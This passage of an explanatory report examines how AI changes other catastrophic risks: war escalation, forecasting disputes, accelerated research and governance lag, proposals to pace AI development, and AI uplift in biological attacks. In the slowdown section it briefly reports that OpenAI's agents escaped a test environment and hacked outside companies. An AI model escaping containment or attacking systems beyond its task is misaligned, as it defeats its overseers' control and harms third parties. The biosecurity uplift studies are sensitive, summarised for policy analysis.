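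The scores measure confidence that a term will rise, not how far it will rise. If a 1% increase and a tenfold increase each had an 85% chance of happening, both would count as "highly likely", so nobody can multiply across a row to get the change in expected harm. The study also varies the amount of conflict and takes the advance of AI as given, so it wouldn't isolate AI's contribution even if it estimated the size of each increase. Kempkey and colleagues point out a risk of double counting, because the spread of AI weapons appears in their accounts of both terrorism and arms races.

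Kempkey and colleagues use a similar product for the chance that a smaller war grows into one between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposite sides, that the conflict escalates, and that efforts to calm it fail. None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They argue that this doesn't prove the danger was low, since the pressure to escalate may have been high while efforts to calm the conflicts kept succeeding.

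If they're right, a small loss of control could matter a great deal. Suppose those efforts succeed 99% of the time, and AI lowers this to 98% by speeding up decisions or spreading false reports. That doubles the failure rate, and with it the risk of war. The change would be hard to detect from the historical record. The chance of avoiding war in all of 50 dangerous confrontations would be about 61% at the higher success rate and 36% at the lower one, so a record without war would be unsurprising either way. AI that raised the success rate to 99.5% would halve the risk, and that would be just as hard to detect.

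### The case against single probabilities

Some critics think experts shouldn't put single probabilities on these risks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from about 10% to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". These estimates mostly concern AI as the hazard. To measure AI's indirect effect on another risk, an analyst has to estimate that risk with and without AI and subtract one from the other. If the two estimates are 4% and 3%, and each could be wrong by a factor of three, AI could be either raising or lowering the risk. The difference is less uncertain if the same errors affect both estimates, because they partly cancel.

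AI as Normal Technology argues that forecasters without comparable past events could still derive a probability from a good theory, as physicists do, but that no such theory exists for extinction from AI. It concludes that estimates of this risk are not justified well enough for a government to impose burdensome policies on people who disagree.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes a more technical objection, that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a sensible guess for the chance of rolling one. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. Two sides are definitely blank, so as many as four could have stars. Lohn calls this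 4/6 the Plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence against it has not ruled out. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from ignorance about the three unseen sides.

Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts might both put the risk at 25%, one meaning (0.25, 0.75, 0) and the other (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), because the ratio of evidence for and against is the same. The first claims to understand the risk completely, while the second knows almost nothing about it. More research would therefore be much more useful to a government advised by the second.

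The distinction is useful for indirect effects, where researchers often understand one link in a chain well but know very little about the next. Lohn gives the example of an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The result is evidence of how the models behave in the simulation, but researchers don't know how far real leaders would follow such advice, and they would have to guess that to turn the 95% into a probability of nuclear war.

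### Why decisions still need some weighting

People who have to act must weigh risks even when the evidence is poor. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $4 if Lohn's die shows a star. The ticket is worth buying if the chance of a star is more than 1/4, but you can't tell whether it is from the Belief of 1/6 and the Plausibility of 4/6. You must still buy or refuse, and if you want to come out ahead, buying means acting as though the chance is at least 1/4. A health ministry that chooses between DNA screening and more hospital beds is making the same kind of bet, whether or not it writes down a number.

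In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a practical case for estimating AI risks. Insurers have to price them, companies have to judge their own exposure, and governments may have to pay for the damage. They grant that many possible harms are still too unfamiliar to list, let alone assign probabilities to. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Writing more scenarios would identify some dangers that nobody had thought of, but the probabilities would still be the underwriters' judgements.

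Lohn's position is closer to this than it may seem. Belief and Plausibility are also numbers, and Lohn mainly wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An analyst could put those questions to the underwriters too.

A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median answers imply that safeguards would cut the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the experts had overestimated the benefit tenfold, the safeguards would still save at least 85 lives a year, and a government could ask whether that justified their cost. The Federation of American Scientists takes a related approach, recommending policies that would work in several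 possible futures for AI instead of predicting one. This approach suits measures that are cheap or useful anyway. It helps less with an expensive choice such as slowing AI down, which could delay both new vaccines and new weapons, because the decision depends on which effect is larger.

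## Faster technological change and slower rule-making

AI speeds up research in general, so the pace of technological change may itself be a risk factor. New dangers could appear faster than governments can write rules for them, but faster progress could also end some older dangers sooner.

### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world would make in a century at its recent pace. They expect that within two decades AI systems will together be able to do about as much research as all human scientists, a point they call parity. The faster progress would begin soon after that.

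The argument starts from the premise that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's research effort, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work, grows about 25-fold. This is because companies have 2.5 times as much hardware for running AI each year, and efficiency improvements let each unit do ten times as much work. The effect on total research effort is small at first. If AI supplied 1% of the total, a year of 25-fold growth would raise the total by about a quarter, but the following year would multiply it by nearly six.

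Progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. When S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, S must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. S must then grow by 40% a year to make up for discoveries getting harder. After a decade, S would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, times its original level.

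MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that in the decade after parity, even in their conservative scenario.

| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for training AI | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of the software | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Hardware for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

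The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. The aggressive one assumes that AI systems improve their own software and that each improvement helps them find the next, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider about as likely as not. Both scenarios extrapolate trends measured before 2025. Those trends could fade, but the margin for error is wide, because in the model AI research effort would only have to double each year to produce a century of progress in a decade.

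### Experiments, factories and adoption

In the model, research consists only of thinking, but scientists also have to run experiments, some of which take a fixed time. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take a tenth as long. If a quarter of the work couldn't be sped up, the project would take at least a quarter as long, however capable the AI was.

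MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials slowed medicine. AI could also design better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They allow for the remaining delays by raising the effort required to 10,000 times the original, still far below 10 million.

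That allowance may be too small. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher model, in which researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. A 10 million-fold increase would then bring progress to about 13 times its present speed, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. Progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade, so the average over the ten years would be about seven times the present speed, and lower once discoveries got harder. But lawmakers would struggle to keep up with even fifty years of progress in a decade.

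Manufacturing adds another delay, because a weapon must be built before it can do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories and more robots, with output doubling every few years or even months. The resulting economy could produce far bigger nuclear arsenals, which would weaken one of Ord's reasons for thinking a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction. But in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, so this industrial growth would probably come later than the advances in design.

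People also take time to adopt new technology, which may slow protection more than attack. A vaccine protects a population only after regulators have approved it, factories have made it and most people have taken it, whereas a single group can release a pathogen. The average pace of progress is therefore a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A few years' progress in biology could change the danger from pandemics far more than a century's worth of new mathematics.

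### What AI has sped up so far

AI companies' own research is the best place to look for early signs of acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked, though running time may be a poor guide to progress. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

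OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August. Its supply of computing power had grown too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI agents. The company believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, though probably by less than such counts suggest.

The prediction concerns the years after parity, so none of this refutes it. But the bottlenecks OpenAI expects support the objection about experiments, since testing an idea about AI takes computing power however quickly an agent generates it. Acceleration will probably also be uneven. AI's most striking successes so far have been in mathematics, where a computer can check a result without a laboratory.

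### Governance lag

If every part of society sped up equally, history would unfold in the same way, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster technological change because people can't think or negotiate ten times as fast. They compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

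The time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the rules or defences that contain it is the governance lag. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). A simple queue shows why a lag that is tolerable now could become dangerous. On average,

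hazards without rules = hazards arriving per year × years needed to regulate each one

| New hazards per decade | Years to regulate each | Average number without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

If hazards arrive ten times as fast, governments must regulate each one in a year instead of ten just to stay where they were.

Faster progress can leave more hazards unregulated at once without increasing the total danger. Suppose a century's worth of progress brings twenty hazards, and each stays unregulated for ten years. The total exposure is 200 hazard-years whether the hazards arrive over a hundred years or over ten. Faster arrival increases the total danger only if the hazards make one another worse or if having many at once slows rule-making.

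Rule-making would probably slow down if new hazards appeared in quick succession, because legislators and experts can attend to only so much at once. Suppose a legislature handles one hazard at a time and takes two years over each. If a new hazard appears every five years, each goes unregulated for two years, for a total of 40 unregulated years across twenty hazards. If one appears every six months, a backlog forms and the twentieth hazard goes unregulated for more than 30 years. The total rises to 325 years, about eight times as many.

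Rules can lag far behind technology, as they have for synthetic DNA. In 2002 the virologist Eckard Wimmer's team announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders, but left the checks voluntary. In 2024 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 a new administration told officials to revise or replace it. Twenty-three years after the poliovirus experiment, the United States still had no settled requirement. Many large suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily for years, which reduced the danger, but an attacker could still look for a supplier that didn't.

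Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal powers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials judged its abilities similar to theirs. Neither action required a new law. Officials could intervene this way because a few companies controlled the models, which isn't true of many other technologies.

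### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be so dangerous that even a short delay in making rules for them would be too long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

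Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something forbidden, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups can make, but the physicists who discovered fission had no way to arrange that in advance.

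Other black balls would be dangerous even if no individual wanted to commit mass murder, because they might give powerful states an overwhelming reason to strike first, or let millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe.

AI could speed up the discovery of new technologies, including any that would destroy civilization by default, though it would not change which technologies are possible. Faster discovery would be dangerous if the institutions needed to survive such a technology take a fixed number of years to build. The faster pace might matter less if AI also helped to build those institutions.

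There is little evidence for Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Humanity has survived every invention so far, but survivors would observe that no matter how many inventions that could destroy civilization remained undiscovered. Bostrom's possible remedies are also dangerous. Surveillance good enough to catch every potential attacker would give a government the means to oppress people permanently.

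### State risks and step risks

Bostrom also distinguishes two kinds of risk that respond differently to the speed of technological change. State risks, such as that of an asteroid strike, build up the longer the world stays vulnerable to them. Step risks come from a transition, such as the first use of a new technology, and don't grow just because the transition is delayed.

Faster progress shortens exposure to a state risk if technology ends that risk. A civilisation that learned to deflect any asteroid in ten years instead of a hundred would face a tenth of the danger in the meantime. But the risk of nuclear war might end only through a political settlement, which faster research wouldn't necessarily bring forward. Faster progress also brings step risks closer together, leaving less time to prepare for each and to learn from the one before.

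In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to weigh these effects by asking what would happen if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) arrived a year later. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of AI safety research would lower that chance by one percentage point. But a delay would also mean another year without a safe superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers.

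McAleese took the estimates of those other risks from Ord. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards together add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

New technologies other than AI change the comparison. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-caused dangers combine to about 8% over the century. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10% for AI and leaves open whether delay would still reduce the total. But the choice is about a one-year delay, so annual risks are the right comparison. If the 8% were spread evenly over the century, a year's delay would add about 0.08 percentage points, still far less than the one point it saved. If the whole 8% fell within the next ten years, a year's delay would add 0.8 points,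 nearly cancelling the benefit.

The calculation can't settle the question because the 50% and the one point a year are both guesses, which McAleese calls very uncertain. It also assumes that a safe superintelligence would eliminate every other risk, and leaves out what less capable AI might do beforehand. If AI made engineered pandemics possible sooner, delaying AI could delay those too.

The calculation is also of little use for judging AI's indirect effects, because its only reason for delay is the danger that AI itself destroys humanity's prospects. Without that danger, every remaining entry favours speed, because McAleese credits AI with protecting against other hazards but doesn't count its help in creating them.

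### Whether faster growth can be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell built a model in which faster growth often lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

Faster technological change shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through ten dangerous levels, each with an annual risk of catastrophe of 0.1%. At ten years per level, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. At five years per level, it falls to about 4.9%, because the world spends half as long in danger.

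Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival is worth more to them. If governments respond to this preference, risk first rises as technology becomes more powerful and then falls as societies spend more on protection. In that case, faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if rapid change is itself dangerous. Governance lag could create either condition. In the example with ten levels, the danger at each level ends when the next level arrives, whereas in the queue of hazards each danger lasts until a government has written the rules for it. If writing them takes ten years however fast technology advances, reaching the next technology sooner doesn't shorten the danger. The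 model's optimistic result therefore depends on new technology and wealth, rather than slower institutions, removing old dangers.

Faster technological change probably raises some risks and lowers others. Better sensors could find an asteroid without any new treaty, but cheap DNA synthesis doesn't become safer when attention moves to newer technologies. Faster growth looks most useful against natural hazards, which are already the smallest risks on Ord's list.

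### Developing defences first

Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, which can matter a great deal even if the world ends up with the same technologies. In the earlier example in which AI improved both attack and defence, the ten-year risk was more than twice as high when the offensive improvement arrived five years before the defensive one as it was in the reverse order.

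AI could make this easier, because the same system can work on a detector today and a vaccine tomorrow, so a funder could redirect research far more quickly than by training new scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend putting protective technologies first, including some against pathogens. One government or charity can start on this part of the policy alone, but the other part, slowing dangerous research, usually needs agreement among rivals.

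It is also hard to know which technologies are protective. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a nuclear-armed state that develops an effective missile shield. It could then attack without fear of retaliation, and a rival that expected this might strike before the shield was ready. This is a reason to favour protections that don't make an attack safer for the attacker, such as clean indoor air, which protects a population from many infections without threatening any other.

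### Writing rules faster

Another reply is to use AI to shorten the lag. AI can analyse evidence and draft regulations much faster than officials can, but it can't do much about election calendars, court cases or negotiations between parties that distrust each other. Suppose research and drafting take up three of the ten years needed for a rule, and AI eliminates those three years. With twenty new hazards a decade, an average of fourteen would still be without rules at any given time.

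Governments might gain more by starting earlier. For resources in space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as the start of an AI-driven explosion in research. The same approach to dangerous technologies would let legislators debate a rule before anyone needed it. If they began eight years before each hazard arrived, the lag would shrink from ten years to two, and the average number of unregulated hazards would fall from twenty to four. But they would have to foresee each hazard well enough to write a sensible rule.

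Waiting for much better AI to solve the problem would be risky, because some dangers may arrive first. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to adopt AI tools for advice and decision-making in advance, and to remove procedures that would stop officials from using them. Some of those procedures exist for good reason. Public consultation takes months partly because it gives people time to spot mistakes, and a legislature that spent only a year on each rule and passed twenty a decade would probably make more mistakes.

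### Slowing AI down

The third possibility is to slow the arrival of new hazards. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. These tools would let society gain time for security measures and oversight if needed.

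The letter's main argument for government involvement is that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported slowing the pace if necessary to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

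*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. AI companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors and let government help pace the most advanced development. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would be delayed.

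A wait of that length would do little about governance lag for other hazards. Suppose each new generation of models takes six months to develop and is followed by a 75-day wait, and that new hazards arrive at the same rate as the models. The wait would reduce the number of new hazards per decade from twenty to about fourteen. If each still took ten years to regulate, an average of fourteen would be without rules at any time, the same improvement as AI achieved by cutting three years of research and drafting. The wait is more useful for testing the new model, including whether it helps with weapons, before it is used to design a stronger one.

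Restrictions on one model may also push work to others. In August 2026, after OpenAI limited research on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. If a law slowed only the most advanced models, companies could shift work to other models on a larger scale. Some of that work might be safer, but some might speed up the kind of research the law was meant to slow.

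Critics also distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Heavy testing requirements could protect large companies from smaller competitors, which is a reason to have people outside those companies write the rules and run the tests. But a company's interest in slower competition doesn't show that a slower pace would be less safe.

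The harm from a slowdown depends on what it delays. By McAleese's figures, three more months of exposure to nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards would add less than 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. Delaying an important medicine by three months could cause many deaths, though it would hardly affect humanity's long-term survival. Exempting medical research from the slowdown would avoid some of that harm, but regulators would then have to distinguish it from biological research that could help an attacker.

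## Attack and defence in biology

Research on viruses can lead to vaccines or weapons, and AI can speed up the development of both. Whether AI makes pandemics more or less dangerous therefore depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to prevent or withstand an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military studies, where scholars compare how much each side must invest to win.

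People also use the term for other things, such as how tempting it is to attack or how much damage an attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that a single definition could usefully cover them all. In biology, these things can change independently. If AI helped many more people cause small outbreaks, attacks would become more common, but the worst possible attack would do no more damage than before.

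### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

AI can make attackers and defenders more productive at the same time, much as if both had invested more. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's simple 2019 models of hacking and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, then the defender as investment keeps growing.

In hacking, for example, an attacker and a defender might independently search a program that has 100 flaws. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed.

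| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

If AI improves the attacker's and defender's searches for flaws equally, its effect depends on how good those searches were before. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender finds nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use.

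*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military cases, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. It describes biotechnology as particularly favourable to attackers, because even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker AI.

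Differences between pandemics and hacking support this view. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Programmers can also remove flaws before anyone attacks, but doctors can't easily vaccinate people against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Cleaning indoor air can protect people from new viruses in advance, because it removes many airborne germs, including unknown ones. So when both sides invest more, the attacker probably gains if each new germ needs its own remedy, and the defender may gain if one protection covers many germs.

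### Where an attacker can fail

A biological attack can fail at several stages, and AI is more useful at some than at others.

| Stage | How AI might help | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Explaining and combining published science | Enough judgement to spot bad advice |
| Getting supplies | General advice | Equipment, materials and someone willing to sell them |
| Laboratory work | Help with finding mistakes | Practical skill, time and a place to work |
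| Release | Help with planning | Physical access |
| Avoiding detection | Less need to ask other people for help | Suppliers, neighbours and AI companies who notice nothing |

The attacker has to get through every stage, so modest help at each one compounds. If each of the five stages had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. Making one stage certain to succeed would raise that to about 6%, but raising every stage to 70% would bring it to about 17%. A chatbot that helps a little with every stage could matter more than a program that completely solves one. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because they can stop the whole attack by reliably blocking any one stage.

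A dangerous release can also be accidental. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and laboratories that can't afford proper safety systems. Most of them will mean no harm, but more experiments create more chances for an accident.

### Chatbots and design tools

Participants in discussions held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished the dangers of general chatbots from those of specialised biological design tools. Chatbots give more people access to knowledge and help with solving problems, so they may increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. They are most useful to people who are already skilled, and may increase the maximum harm those people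 could do.

Design tools have medical uses. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an AI industry group, describes a model that in 2025 produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible route to treatment. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a model that generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Many AI-generated designs don't work, so somebody still has to make and test them.

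One study found that only 3% of 375 of these tools had any safeguards against misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite another study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and free for anyone to download and modify.

AI agents are also making the tools easier to use, which weakens the distinction between the two dangers. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could carry out the first steps of using such tools. An agent that could complete the remaining steps would give a less skilled person some of an expert's abilities.

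Keeping a risky tool private may not work for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate a biological AI tool from limited public information. The institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if they can, limits on access to the original may lose much of their value.

### What trials have found

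Early studies found little effect. RAND, an American research institute, compared people planning mock attacks with and without a chatbot and concluded in 2024 that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly as models improved.

The results changed in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that in an Anthropic trial using stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concluded that the company couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker, so Anthropic released it with stronger protections. That spring, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

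But answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. It gave participants a harmless task with bacteria and compared those using an AI model with those using only the internet. Such studies can take months to plan and run, and most of the early ones had ten participants or fewer.

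*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus, using a harmless stand-in. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

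The chatbots made no clear difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with chatbots making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other measures looked slightly better for AI. In the chatbot group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, one of the easier tasks, compared with 55% in the internet group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the chatbot group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots probably helped a little, but both groups rated YouTube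 more helpful than any chatbot.

The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that the company Scale AI ran with SecureBio. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most of them did one long programming task each. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a single task. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

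One explanation for the gap is that novices lack practical laboratory skill. Another is that many of them followed plans that could not have worked, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found by rereading the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, people had to choose the right materials before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate among them at 41%.

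The chatbots in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the 2025 trial is only weak evidence that the models of late 2026 would help as little as the ones it tested.

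### Whether hands-on skill still protects us

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain through experience. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on it as a barrier to building weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They think people can put much of what such projects require into words, which a chatbot can then pass on. After questioning three models from 2024, they concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

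However, nobody carried out the instructions. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough to judge the answers, which a novice often can't do. The novices in the 2025 trial had newer models and still received a lot of bad advice. A beginner may not be able to get the right answer from a model even when the model can produce it.

Sceptics also point to obstacles that advice doesn't remove. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect novices to struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and supplies, so an attacker working alone would face difficulties that the trial left out. But a determined attacker might also have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

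Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. They and their SecureBio colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. If they are right, some people with a little training and no great talent, the group that worries biosecurity experts least, may be closer to being dangerous than the experts assume.

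Automation could weaken the skill barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and direct the machines that carry it out. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Someone without laboratory skills would rely on the skills of the people who built the laboratory, who could refuse the request.

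The sceptics were largely right about what novices could do with the models of 2024 and 2025. Their argument about skill has weakened since then, as models give better advice and machines do more of the work. Their argument about materials has held up better, because a chatbot that can correct a plan still can't supply the materials for it.

The outlook is also different for people who already have skills and money. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, similarly said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast,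 but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

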